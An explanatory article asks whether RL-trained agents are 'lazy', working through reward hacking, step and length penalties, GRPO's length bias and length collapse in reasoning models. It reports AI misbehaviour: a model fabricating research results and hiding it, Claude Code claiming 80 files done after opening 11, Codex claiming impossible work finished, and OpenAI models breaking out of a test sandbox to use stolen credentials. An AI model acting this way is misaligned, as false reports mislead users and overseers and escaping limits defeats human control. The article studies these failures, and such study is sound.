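# Do AI systems get lazy? Effort-saving and reward-seeking shortcuts in reinforcement learning

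## What counts as laziness in a trained agent

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by letting it try actions and giving it a numerical reward for how well it did, so that it becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. Engineers have long used RL to train game-playing programs and robots, and they now also use it to train the language models behind chatbots and coding tools. A system that chooses its own actions is called an agent. Some agents stop before they finish the job, or collect the reward without doing the job, and people have started calling them lazy.

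In a July 2026 Fortune article, *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026), computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio calls reward hacking a sort of "laziness" in which models "take the path of least resistance in spite of the rules given to them". Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way that does not achieve what the designer wanted. Bengio's example is a model that is told not to fabricate research results but does so anyway because it is easier, then covers up what it did.

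He claims that models cut corners and that they do so because it is less work. There is little doubt that models cut corners, but the claim about what causes them to do it needs its own evidence.

### A working definition

In *The Psychology and Philosophy of Laziness*, the psychiatrist and philosopher Neel Burton counts people as lazy when they can do something they ought to do but are reluctant because of the effort. This is close to ordinary usage, and it gives a working definition for agents: a lazy agent can do the work, has reason to do it, and avoids it because it takes effort.

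Other definitions are possible. In *The many faces of laziness*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2024) describes one kind of lazy person who often believes that acting now would be better all things considered and that it will take effort, but fails to act for lack of motivation, with no standard excuse such as depression. He also describes other kinds, including people who spend too little time on work, and finds no core shared by all of them. Devolder, in *Why being 'lazy' at work may be a good thing*, focuses on reasons. In her view, someone who does less than the job requires because they can't be bothered is lazy, while someone who holds back because of a chronic illness is practising "justified effort management". The working definition is suitable here because Bengio's claim is about why models take shortcuts, and we could not test that claim with a definition based only on hours worked or words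 written.

With a machine, each part of the definition needs separate evidence. Ability is the easiest to check, since one can ask again and push harder. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) asked GPT-4o, now an old OpenAI model, for a 1,000-word essay and got 326 words. When they told it to be as exhaustive as possible and made its word choice slightly more random, they got 988, so 326 words was not its limit. A reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek went from 130 words to 712, still well short, so inability may explain part of its shortfall. The experiment used only three prompts and changed two settings at once. When the prompt asked for a list of challenges in AI alignment, the same changes made GPT-4o's answer slightly shorter, 269 words instead of 299.

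It is harder to establish whether an agent has reason to do the work, and whether it avoids the work because of the effort. Both depend on what happened in training.

### How reward shapes an agent

Suppose a company wants an agent to check three invoices for errors. The agent's *state* at any moment is how many invoices it has opened and what it found in them. Its possible *actions* are to open and check the next invoice or to submit its report. The report is a form with one box per invoice, and submitting it ticks every box, even for invoices the agent never opened. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its next action, usually a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a probability for each action. Before training, the policy might give opening and submitting equal probability.

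After each action, the training program computes a single number called the *reward*. The company wants well-checked invoices, but the program cannot measure how well they were checked. Instead, it gives one point for every ticked box when the report arrives, and zero before then. These points are a *proxy reward*, the reward that training computes as a stand-in for what the designer wants.

The *return* is the total reward over a whole trial. Designers often make later rewards count for less by means of a *discount factor*, written γ, which lies between 0 and 1. If the successive rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the return is

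G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

An agent that opens k invoices before submitting receives its only reward after k steps, so its return is that reward multiplied by γ^k. The table lists the return for each k, first under the tick-box reward and then under a stricter reward that gives one point for each invoice the computer's log shows as opened.

| Invoices opened | Pay per ticked box, γ = 1 | Pay per ticked box, γ = 0.9 | Pay per opened invoice, γ = 0.9 | Pay per opened invoice, γ = 0.6 |
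|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.70 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.43 | 1.62 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.19 | 2.19 | 0.65 |

In a common training method, the program runs many trials and calculates how much better or worse each one did than the average of comparable trials. This difference is called the *advantage*. The program then adjusts the network to make actions from trials with a positive advantage more likely and actions from trials with a negative advantage less likely.

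With the tick-box reward and no discount (γ = 1), every trial earns 3, so every advantage is zero and training does not change the policy. An agent that began by submitting an empty report half the time will keep doing so. It would look lazy, even though its training never favoured less work. If γ is lowered to 0.9, delay reduces the return, so the empty report has the highest return and training favours it.

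The stricter reward fixes this, and at γ = 0.9 the agent does best by opening all three invoices. At a much steeper discount, γ = 0.6, it does best by stopping after two, so an agent that stops there is following its reward exactly. The company would say the agent had reason to open the third invoice, but the reward gave it reason not to. If a human comparison fits at all, the agent is closer to Devolder's justified effort management than to laziness.

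Language models learn by the same procedure. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes their policy as a probability distribution over the next token (a piece of text). The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training samples responses, scores them, and shifts the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) so that high-scoring responses become more probable.

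All of this happens in training. A deployed model normally receives no reward, but *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of methods for learning from rewards, describes exceptions in which a reward program picks the best of several drafts or guides a revision after training has ended. Even in these systems, the model's parameters don't change. So if the company's invoice agent submits empty reports once deployed, it is following the policy it learned in training, with no points at stake.

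Some writers deny that a model gets reward even during training. In *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, Sam Ringer argues that RL is less like giving a dog a biscuit for sitting than like breeding from the dogs that sit and killing those that don't. This eventually produces a dog that sits on command, although no dog ever had a biscuit. Alex Turner similarly argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that rewarding an agent for picking up trash strengthens its routines for recognising and seeking trash, without making reward its goal. In a later post, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner rejects the view, which he attributes to Bengio, that RL produces reward maximisers by definition. He also notes that different motives can produce identical behaviour. A shortcut alone therefore can't show that an agent is lazy, because it looks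 the same whether the agent was avoiding work, pursuing reward or repeating a habit.

### Behaviour that people call lazy

"Laziness" covers several different observations. The simplest is that a model does less than asked, as with GPT-4o's 326-word essay. *LIFEBench* (2025), a test of how well models follow length instructions, found that some models openly declined long assignments, often citing excessive length or platform constraints. Others called the task impractical and produced an outline or an unfinished story. The paper calls these "lazy generation strategies" and does not attribute them to inherent limits of the models.

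Scoring without doing the task is a separate behavior, called reward hacking or specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot arm that was meant to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent flipped the red block upside down instead. Krakovna and colleagues blame the task specification rather than the learning algorithm, which did find a way to get the reward.

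An agent may also report work it did not do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Fortune about a user who asked Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to go through 80 files. The agent reported that it had finished all 80, but it had opened only 11. Fortune heard the story secondhand, so it is better as an illustration than as proof.

The empty invoice report would count as all of these at once, which helps explain why people confuse them. They can also occur separately. For example, a model that openly declines to write a long essay does less than asked but makes no false claim. Nolan writes that OpenAI has acknowledged that its Codex coding agent sometimes claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks, including a change to code that did not exist. Claiming to have completed an impossible task is a false report, and a serious fault in a tool that people rely on,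 but it isn't laziness, because the agent could not have done the task.

### Effort as a count and effort as a cost

An observer can count an agent's effort in steps, energy, tokens or files opened, but the agent may have no reason to avoid that effort. People usually feel the effort of hard work, and psychologists can measure what people will give up to avoid it. An agent may have no such feeling. In the undiscounted tick-box case, opening three invoices takes three more steps than opening none, but the return is the same. The reward also doesn't include the cost of the electricity.

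Evidence from recent language models also suggests that agents do not treat token count as something to minimise. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) examines the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers or acts. On tasks that models solved at every level, they used far more tokens at high effort than at low effort, although the extra reasoning brought no extra success. An agent averse to using tokens might be expected to return to the shorter route it had already found at low effort. When reasoning was switched off, the agents took longer sequences of actions. This evidence is not decisive, because a high setting itself pushes the model to write more, and a diligent employee told to be thorough might also overdo an easy job. But it is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to save tokens whenever the outcome allows.

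A shortcut does not always save work. Flipping a block is easier than stacking it, so Bengio's phrase "least resistance" fits that case well. It fits less well when the exploit keeps the agent busy, as with a boat-racing agent that circled for points instead of finishing the race. It also seems a poor fit for a much larger incident that Nolan treats as an extreme version of the same behaviour. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI models broke out of their isolated environment, exploited an unknown software flaw and used stolen credentials to get into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the models were looking for the answers to the test.

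To show that effort is the cause, an experimenter would have to keep the reward fixed and change only the amount of work. Suppose the invoice agent submits empty reports when checking takes fifty steps but opens every invoice when checking takes one. That would be evidence of laziness, or at least of sensitivity to effort. If the agent kept exploiting the form even when that took longer than honest checking, saving effort would not explain its behavior. The obvious alternative is that it is pursuing the score.

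Bengio told Fortune that a model might save effort because developers train it to solve problems without too much computing power, which costs money. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, told the magazine that models learned to write at length because human graders tended to prefer long answers. Long answers cost more, so developers pushed for shorter ones, and where they pushed too far, models began to do less than asked. If he is right, training produced both the long answers and the tendency to do too little.

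Neither account explains why extra work would lower an agent's return. A company's wish to save money has that effect only if it enters training, for instance as a discount on late rewards or a penalty on long answers. So explaining why an agent seems to be avoiding work requires finding out what would make extra effort lower its return.

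## Agents that do less because effort costs them reward

Engineers often deliberately penalize effort, subtracting from an agent's reward each time it takes a step or applies force. They do this because a robot that thrashes its joints wears them out, and a program that takes a thousand steps to do a ten-step task wastes time. The penalty gives the agent a reason to do less, and sometimes the agent then does nothing at all.

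### Three ways to charge for effort

The simplest charge is a step penalty. If finishing the task pays R, each step costs c and the agent takes N steps, then its undiscounted return is

G = R − cN

A per-step penalty usually applies to idle steps too, so the agent can reduce the total only by finishing sooner or ending the trial some other way. A length penalty on a language model works the same way but applies to tokens instead of steps.

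Robots often pay for force instead. At each step the agent chooses a force for every joint, a₁, a₂ and so on, and the training program subtracts

λ(a₁² + a₂² + …)

where λ sets the price. Because the formula squares each force, halving a force cuts its cost to a quarter. If the robot can do a job at half the force in twice as many steps, the job costs half as much. A motionless robot that applies no force pays nothing. A step penalty therefore favours haste, while a motor penalty favours slowness and, at the extreme, standing still.

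Discounting instead multiplies later rewards by γ for every step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 after 10 steps and 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 after 100. In the university lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, Gao (2021) suggests reading a discount factor of 0.9 as a 10% chance at each step that there will be no next step. On that reading, a factor of 0.99 means a 1% chance.

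Discounting alone can't make a job worse than doing nothing if the job's only reward is positive, because the discounted reward never falls below zero. Discounting matters when the agent must choose between a quick payoff and a slow one. An exercise in *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, compares two actions. The first gives the agent +50 at once, followed by a hundred steps at −1 each, and the second reverses the signs. Without discounting, the first is worth −50 and the second +50. They are equally good at a discount factor of about 0.984, so the agent should choose the second at 0.99 but the first at 0.98. Discounting also shrinks late penalties, which gives an agent a reason to put off a loss.

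### When doing nothing pays best

Suppose an agent can attempt a task or decline it. Success pays 1 and failure pays nothing. An attempt takes 30 steps at 0.02 a step, which comes to 0.6, and declining costs nothing. If p is the agent's chance of success, an attempt is worth

p × 1 − 30 × 0.02 = p − 0.6

At a 50% success rate, trying has an expected return of −0.1, so the best policy is to decline. At 90%, the expected return is +0.3. The break-even point is 60%, and a discount factor of 0.99 per step would raise it to about 70%, because the reward for success comes at the end while most of the penalty for effort comes earlier.

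An agent that succeeds in 50% of its attempts might reach 90% with practice, but it only practises when it attempts the task. Suppose it starts by attempting the task in half its trials. Its average return over all trials is −0.05. A successful attempt returns 0.4, an advantage of +0.45 over that average, and a failed one returns −0.6, an advantage of −0.55. Declining returns 0, an advantage of +0.05.

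Training strengthens whatever the agent did in its successful attempts, which should make it more skilful. But failures lose more reward than successes gain, so training also makes the agent less likely to attempt the task. If its success rate passes 60% while it is still trying often enough, attempting the task earns more than declining, and the agent recovers. Otherwise, it eventually stops trying. Once the agent always declines, every trial returns 0 and every advantage is zero, so training no longer changes its behaviour, as with the undiscounted tick-box invoices.

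This makes it hard to tell from an idle agent's behavior whether declining is the best policy it could have under this reward. Declining is best if practice would never have taken the agent past 55%, but if practice would have taken it to 90%, the agent has missed a policy that earns more. The only way to find out is to train it further with the cost removed.

### How the price of a step changes the best policy

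In the example above, the agent could only try or decline. Russell and Norvig's best-known illustration gives a robot more choices. It moves around a grid of four squares by three, with one square walled off and two exits, one worth +1 and the other −1. Gao works through the same grid, laid out like this:

| Start | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| | wall | | exit, −1 |
| | | | exit, +1 |

The robot moves in the direction it chooses 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. If it hits a wall, it stays where it is. Every square except the exits gives it the same small reward, usually negative. Gao changes only this reward and gives the best policy for five cases.

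| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| below −1.6284 | generally head for the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 exit |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | take the shortest route to the +1 exit and accept the risk of falling into the other |
| −0.04 | take the safer way round, even when it is longer |
| −0.0221 to 0 | take no risk at all, even if that means bumping into walls many times |
| above 0 | never leave |

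Other policies are best in the gaps between these ranges.

The value of any fixed policy is its average exit reward plus the reward per step times the average number of steps it takes. This value forms a straight line when plotted against the reward per step, which the textbook asks students to prove. The best policy switches where two of these lines cross.

The calculation is simpler for a robot that never slips. Counting the start, it would pass through five squares on the way to the good exit and four on the way to the bad one. With a reward of r per step, the two routes would be worth 5r + 1 and 4r − 1, which are equal at r = −2. If each step lost the robot more than 2 points, it would do better to take the bad exit, which is worth 2 points less but saves a step. When the robot can slip, the values of r at which the best move changes differ from square to square, and by the time r falls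 to −1.6284 the robot already heads from the start towards the bad exit.

With a penalty of 0.04 per step, the robot's expected total reward from the starting position is 0.705. A robot that never slipped would get 0.80, so the risk of slipping lowers the expected reward by almost 0.10. With a smaller penalty of 0.02 per step, the best policy in the square beside the −1 exit is to walk away from the exit, straight into the wall. The robot stays put eight times in ten and otherwise slips up or down, so it needs five tries on average to leave the square. It loses an average of 0.10 in step penalties this way, but has no risk of falling into the exit.

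The same robot therefore makes extra effort when the penalty for each step is small and rushes to a bad exit when the penalty is large. In both cases it gets as much reward as it can.

### Standing still, quitting and pausing

A simulated walking robot can earn much more reward by standing still than by its first attempts at walking, because moving risks a fall as well as using motor effort, which is penalized. Many of these tasks give a survival bonus for every time step the robot stays upright, and a fall ends the bonus. If the bonus is 1 per time step, a robot that stands still for a 1,000-step trial collects 1,000. A beginner that earns another point per time step for moving forward, but falls after 100, collects 200 minus the penalty for motor effort. Learning to walk would eventually earn more than standing still.

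In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018), Horia Mania, Aurelia Guy and Benjamin Recht found that, with the survival bonus, their training method produced walkers that stood in place for a thousand steps. Standing still earned more reward than falling but less than walking, so the walkers got stuck as in the attempt-or-decline example, here with a bonus added. To address this, the researchers subtracted the bonus during training.

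An agent that is penalized at every step, even when it keeps still, has a reason to leave. In another exercise in *Making Complex Decisions*, an agent loses 1 point of reward per step in one state and 2 per step in another. An attempt to leave for good works one time in ten, so an agent that only tries to leave loses 10 points on average from the first state and 20 from the second. An attempt to switch states works eight times in ten. The best policy from the second state is to switch first and then try to leave, which loses 12.5 points on average.

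Leaving is the right answer in that exercise because there is nothing else to do. It becomes a problem when the quickest way to leave is to fail. Suppose the agent in the 30-step task also loses 0.02 for each idle step and can crash immediately for a penalty of 0.2. At a 30% success rate, attempting the task is worth −0.3 on average, so crashing is better. The step penalty, added to get faster work, has made immediate failure the best policy for a beginner.

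A well-known program stopped playing for a different reason. In 2013 the computer scientist Tom Murphy published a program that learned to play Nintendo games from a person's play. It identified which numbers in the console's memory tended to go up as the person played, then searched for button presses that increased them. It played Tetris badly, and just before losing, it paused the game and left it paused.

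Murphy's program searched through possible futures and did not use reward to train a policy, though people often tell this story alongside examples from reinforcement learning. It also had no effort to save, since pressing other buttons carried no penalty. The search scored every future in which the game went on lower than one in which nothing happened. The program paused to put off a loss, so the pause is poor evidence that machines avoid work.

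### What two networks did when length was free

In most of these cases, doing more reduced the agent's reward or risked reducing it. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) tested what happens without such a penalty by having two small neural networks invent a language.

The experiments used two networks, called Speaker and Listener. In each round, Speaker received one of 1,000 possible inputs and sent Listener a message, one symbol at a time. The message ended when Speaker produced an end symbol or the message reached the maximum length, which was 30 in the main experiments. Listener then had to name the input. Training pushed both networks towards correct answers without specifying which messages to use. Speaker learned by reinforcement learning, while Listener learned from the correct answer.

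Some inputs came up far more often than others, as words do in human languages. The most common appeared 13% of the time, a thousand times as often as the rarest. People tend to use short words for common things, a pattern known as Zipf's law of abbreviation, which the linguist George Zipf explained as a way of saving effort. If Speaker had the same tendency, it should have given common inputs short messages.

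Instead, it made almost all its messages close to the maximum length and gave the most common inputs the longest ones. The table gives average message lengths, weighted toward common inputs, for an alphabet of 40 symbols, including the end symbol.

| Code | Average length |
|---|---|
| Networks with no length cost | 29.40 |
| Random typing | 21.30 |
| Networks with a length cost | 7.22 |
| English, 1,000 commonest words | 3.68 |
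| Arabic, 1,000 commonest words | 3.14 |
| Shortest possible code | 2.29 |

The networks could have used messages of two symbols plus the end symbol instead of 30 symbols, since 39 ordinary symbols allow 1,521 such messages and there were only 1,000 inputs. Common inputs also got longer messages than rare ones with alphabets of 5 and 10 symbols. With 1,000 symbols, common inputs no longer got longer messages, but messages were still close to 30 symbols long.

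Looking for the cause, Chaabouni and colleagues found that before training, Speaker had no preference for long messages and behaved like a random typist. Untrained Listeners, however, already responded more distinctly to the kind of long message that trained Speakers produced. Long messages therefore made Listener's job easier, and Speaker lost nothing by sending them. Galke and Raviv (2024), in *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, also explain that the sender was under no pressure to reduce effort, and that every extra symbol multiplied the number of messages it could tell apart. In experiments with artificial languages, people also choose longer messages when length takes no extra effort.

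To test this explanation, the experimenters added a cost to the quantity that training minimises:

new loss = old loss + α × message length

The old loss measures how wrong Listener's answer is, and α is the penalty for each symbol in a message. At α = 0.5, the average message fell from 29.40 symbols to 7.22, and common inputs now got the shorter messages. The task, networks and inputs were the same, so the penalty explains the change.

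The length penalty also made training slower and less likely to succeed, and a higher α made both problems worse. With the 1,000-symbol alphabet, the code came close to the shortest possible at α = 1, but at higher values the networks failed to learn to communicate at all.

### Charging for length only after success

The failures under a high length penalty suggest that the penalty's timing matters as well as its size. In the same kind of game, *LazImpa* (Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux, 2020) lets the networks learn to communicate before penalizing length. The name refers to a "lazy" Speaker, which is penalized for long messages, and an "impatient" Listener, which guesses the input after every symbol and does better the earlier it guesses correctly.

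Speaker's price per symbol depended on how often the pair succeeded:

α = accuracy⁴⁵ / 10

Because the exponent is high, the penalty per symbol stays close to zero for most of training. It is about 0.0009 at 90% accuracy, about 0.064 at 99%, and 0.1 at 100%. The networks can therefore use long messages first and shorten them later.

With both changes, the average message fell from 29.6 symbols to 5.49 when every input counted equally. The four human languages in the comparison averaged 5.46, and the shortest possible code would average 2.96. Common inputs got shorter messages, and all six runs succeeded.

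Rita and colleagues also tested which symbols in each message mattered by replacing them one at a time with random ones and recording whether Listener's answer changed. In the ordinary networks, only 11% of symbols made a difference, about three per message, and these were near the end. In LazImpa, 60% made a difference, and these came first.

The long messages were not a sign of diligence either, since about 26 of the symbols Speaker sent were padding that did not affect the final answer. Training gave Speaker no incentive to drop them, whereas an agent with even a mild built-in preference for less work might have done so. Still, the padding had some use during learning, because the ordinary networks became accurate only once their messages were longer than about 25 symbols.

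In this version, messages shrank only when Rita and colleagues combined the length penalty with an impatient Listener. When they paired the lazy Speaker with an ordinary Listener, messages stayed near the maximum length. The useful symbols were at the end, so shortening a message made the Listener fail, and the penalty dropped along with accuracy. With an impatient Listener and no penalty, messages grew to only about 20 symbols during training and were shorter for common inputs, but they never shrank afterwards. Chaabouni and colleagues did shorten messages with an ordinary Listener, using a penalty that stayed in force when accuracy fell.

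The two experiments are good evidence that a trained network does not save effort by default, at least on the one measure of effort they used. But they tested small networks of an older type on a single game. A large language model first learns from human writing, so it may pick up human habits of brevity before reward training begins. The experiments can't rule that out, but they do put the burden of proof on anyone who says that reward training makes agents save effort even when effort isn't penalized.

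### Remedies and what they can break

LazImpa's approach, called annealing when the penalty rises gradually, also suits the attempt-or-decline task. If steps carry no penalty at first, even an agent with a 50% success rate gains from trying. Once the agent succeeds 90% of the time, the designer can raise the penalty to 0.02 per step, and trying will still be worth +0.3. But if the agent later faces harder tasks and succeeds on only 50% of them, the full penalty makes declining the best policy again, however carefully the designer introduced it. And if the penalty falls whenever performance falls, as in LazImpa, the agent may never learn a method that takes fewer steps but temporarily lowers its performance.

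Another remedy is reward shaping, which rewards the agent for making progress. A reward of 1/30 of a point for each of the 30 steps would more than offset the 0.02 penalty per step, so even a beginner would gain from starting, whether or not it ever finished. If it could step back without losing any reward, it could also repeat the same step and collect the reward each time.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to prevent this. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s) for how promising it is, and pays the agent for the change in score when it moves to the next state s′:

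extra reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, stepping back loses exactly what stepping forward gained, so the agent gains nothing by repeating the loop. If all final states have a score of zero, the extra rewards over a whole trial add up to the same total whatever the agent does, so they don't change the best policy. Shaping of this kind can help an agent discover that trying is worthwhile, but it can't change whether trying is worthwhile. If the agent's success rate can't rise above 50%, an attempt is still worth −0.1 overall, and the agent should still decline.

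Exploration bonuses instead reward the agent for trying something new or unpredictable. A bonus of 0.15 per attempt would raise the value of trying at a 50% success rate from −0.1 to +0.05, so the agent keeps practising. The designer eventually has to remove the bonus, because it gives the agent a reason to keep making attempts that aren't worth the effort, but removing it before the success rate reaches 60% can let the attempts die out as before. Both communication experiments used a milder version that rewarded Speaker for varying its choice of symbols.

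A novelty bonus added to stop an agent from standing still can also distract it from its task, and may even leave it standing still. In one form of this, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem, an agent that earns reward for seeing things it can't predict may stop in front of a screen of random static, because the next image is always new.

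## Reasoning models that learn to think less

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it gives an answer. Each token of reasoning costs the developer money and keeps the user waiting, so developers have tried to train models to write less of it, usually by subtracting a little reward for every token. Whether the model then cuts padding or necessary work depends on details of the reward that are easy to get wrong.

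### How GRPO compares answers

Many reasoning models learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate how well an answer will score. GRPO saves computation by dropping this network and comparing several answers to the same question with one another.

In each round, the model writes a group of answers to one question. A program gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. The advantage of answer i is

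Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in the answer gets this same advantage. Training then adjusts the model to increase the average, over all the answers in the group, of

(1/Lᵢ) × Σₜ min(ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ)Aᵢ)

Here Lᵢ is the number of tokens in the answer, and ρᵢₜ is a token's probability under the adjusted model divided by its probability before the adjustment. The clip function keeps ρᵢₜ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small number, which removes the benefit of changing any token's probability much further than that in a single update.

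Suppose a model answers a question four times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation.

| Answer | Tokens | Reward | Advantage | Advantage ÷ tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 500 | 1 | +1 | +0.0020 |
| Right, long | 2,000 | 1 | +1 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong, short | 500 | 0 | −1 | −0.0020 |
| Wrong, long | 2,000 | 0 | −1 | −0.0005 |

Training makes the two right answers more likely and the two wrong ones less likely. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero, as with the tick-box invoices.

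### A length bias without a length penalty

The reward in this example does not depend on length, but the formula divides by length. Training therefore reinforces each token in the short right answer four times as strongly as each token in the long right one, and it discourages each token in the short wrong answer more strongly than each token in the long wrong one. This favours short answers when the model is right and long answers when it is wrong.

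Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and argued that it may help explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement without first copying worked examples, wrote longer and longer answers as training went on. Many people took the longer answers as a sign that its reasoning was improving. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's base model already wrote things like "wait" and "Aha" before any reward training, and that more self-reflection after training did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

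Their fix, Dr. GRPO, removes the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. With it, wrong answers no longer grew steadily longer during training, and the model reasoned just as well. They also found the division by length in several popular open-source versions of PPO, so the problem is older than GRPO.

Other work supports the explanation that wrong answers drive the growth in length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that models trained on both right and wrong answers wrote more than models trained only on right ones. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) adds that a hard training set produces more wrong answers, which pushes length up until the model can solve most of the questions. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base wrote much longer answers when it was wrong than when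 it was right. This is weaker evidence, because hard questions can produce both long answers and mistakes.

The bias seems to affect length more than skill. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on right answers with training on wrong ones and found the same pattern of results with the corrected version of GRPO. Another variant, DAPO, gives every token in the group equal weight, but *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes both DAPO and Dr. GRPO as partial fixes.

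Ordinary GRPO encourages a model to write more on questions it cannot solve, whereas an agent that wanted to save effort would give up on them early.

### How a length penalty can favour worse answers

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, give a common form of length penalty:

reward = 1 − c × length if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong

Suppose the penalty c is 0.0001 per token. A model that writes 2,000 tokens and is right 70% of the time earns an average reward of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If it writes 500 tokens and is right 60% of the time, it earns 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, so training favours the shorter, less accurate answers. If the penalty were 10% lower, the longer answers would earn slightly more, 0.574 compared with 0.573.

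Hard questions make it more difficult to choose c. If c is 0.0001 per token, a right answer longer than 10,000 tokens earns less than a wrong one. On AIME 2025, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, one of the small models that Peng and colleagues tested averaged about 12,000 tokens per answer before they trained it further. A much smaller c would let right answers of that length earn more than wrong ones, but it might do little to shorten a 500-token answer to an easy sum.

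GRPO's comparison within the group adds another problem. If p is the share of answers that are right and L̄ is their average length, then before division by the standard deviation a right answer of length L has an advantage of

(1 − p) − c × (L − pL̄)

In the four-answer example, the right answers average 1,250 tokens, but the formula compares each of them with half that average, 625, because only half the answers are right. A right answer of average length would therefore lose part of its advantage. Peng and colleagues consider this penalty unfair, and it is largest when few answers are right.

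When every answer is right, the penalty can make training strongly discourage the longer ones. Suppose four right answers use 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 tokens. Without a penalty, their advantages are all zero. With one, their rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies those differences, so the advantages become +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training now discourages the longest right answer more strongly than it discouraged the wrong answers in the first example. Making c ten times smaller would not change these advantages, because c cancels out in the division.

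### Length collapse

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, trained models with two published length rewards and tested them on five sets of mathematics and science questions. The cosine reward scores length along a smooth curve. The other reward comes from Kimi k1.5, a Chinese reasoning model. The table gives average accuracy, with the average number of tokens per answer in brackets.

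| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no length reward | 39.3% (745) | 15.9% (697) |
| With cosine reward | 33.7% (463) | 9.5% (9) |
| With Kimi k1.5 reward | 35.9% (424) | 13.3% (98) |

Nine tokens is enough to state an answer but not to work one out. Wang and colleagues use the term "length collapse" for cases where answers shrink drastically while the training reward keeps rising. When they asked the Qwen model trained with the cosine reward to solve an inequality, it gave the correct solution with no working. They also describe a "training collapse", in which length and reward fall together. They saw this with a third method, which adjusts its penalty to the difficulty of the question.

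The higher reward shows that the model was doing what training favoured when it stopped writing out its working, even though this looks lazy. The Llama model was weak to begin with, which may have made collapse more likely. When working rarely leads to a right answer, a model that leaves it out loses little accuracy and avoids the whole penalty.

Peng and colleagues' results don't clearly support their claim that a fixed penalty hurts accuracy most on hard questions. With the small model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, the penalty lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 25.0% to 23.3%, a difference of half a question on a 30-question exam. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy fell from 85.1% to 76.1%, and answers shrank from 1,921 tokens to 421. A second model also lost more accuracy on GSM8K than on AIME 2025. The unpenalized runs used a close relative of GRPO rather than GRPO itself,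 so the penalty may not account for all of these differences.

The kind of penalty seems to affect which questions models answer less accurately. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) compares a fixed length limit with a penalty on right answers based on their length relative to the group average. It also tests its own method, GR³. Token counts are again in brackets.

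| Training | AIME 2024 (hard) | MATH500 (easier) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no length control | 41.0 (12,885) | 87.2 (5,788) |
| Fixed limit of about 4,000 tokens | 32.5 (3,419) | 86.5 (1,438) |
| Penalty relative to the group, weak | 41.4 (9,544) | 76.0 (1,349) |
| Penalty relative to the group, strong | 41.3 (10,412) | 60.5 (1,265) |
| GR³ | 44.0 (8,760) | 88.7 (2,405) |

The fixed limit cut off the long reasoning that hard questions needed but did almost no damage on easier ones. The relative penalty did its damage mainly on the easier questions. The earlier example of a group whose answers were all correct suggests a reason. Easy questions produce few wrong answers to compare with, so length decides most of the advantages, while hard questions still produce enough wrong answers for accuracy to count.

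### Rewarding short wrong answers

The Kimi k1.5 reward also applies to wrong answers. It calculates

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest in group) / (longest in group − shortest in group)

Training multiplies λ by a fixed weight and adds the result to the reward for a right answer. It does the same for a wrong answer only if λ is negative, so a wrong answer can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short.

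The length reward causes a problem on questions the model always gets wrong. Suppose four wrong answers use 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 tokens. Their length rewards are 0, 0, −0.17 and −0.5, and GRPO turns these into advantages of +0.82, +0.82, 0 and −1.63. The two shortest answers have positive advantages, so training makes them more likely. Without the length reward, all four advantages would be zero. On such questions, the model learns to give wrong answers quickly, and it may never write the long attempt that would have succeeded.

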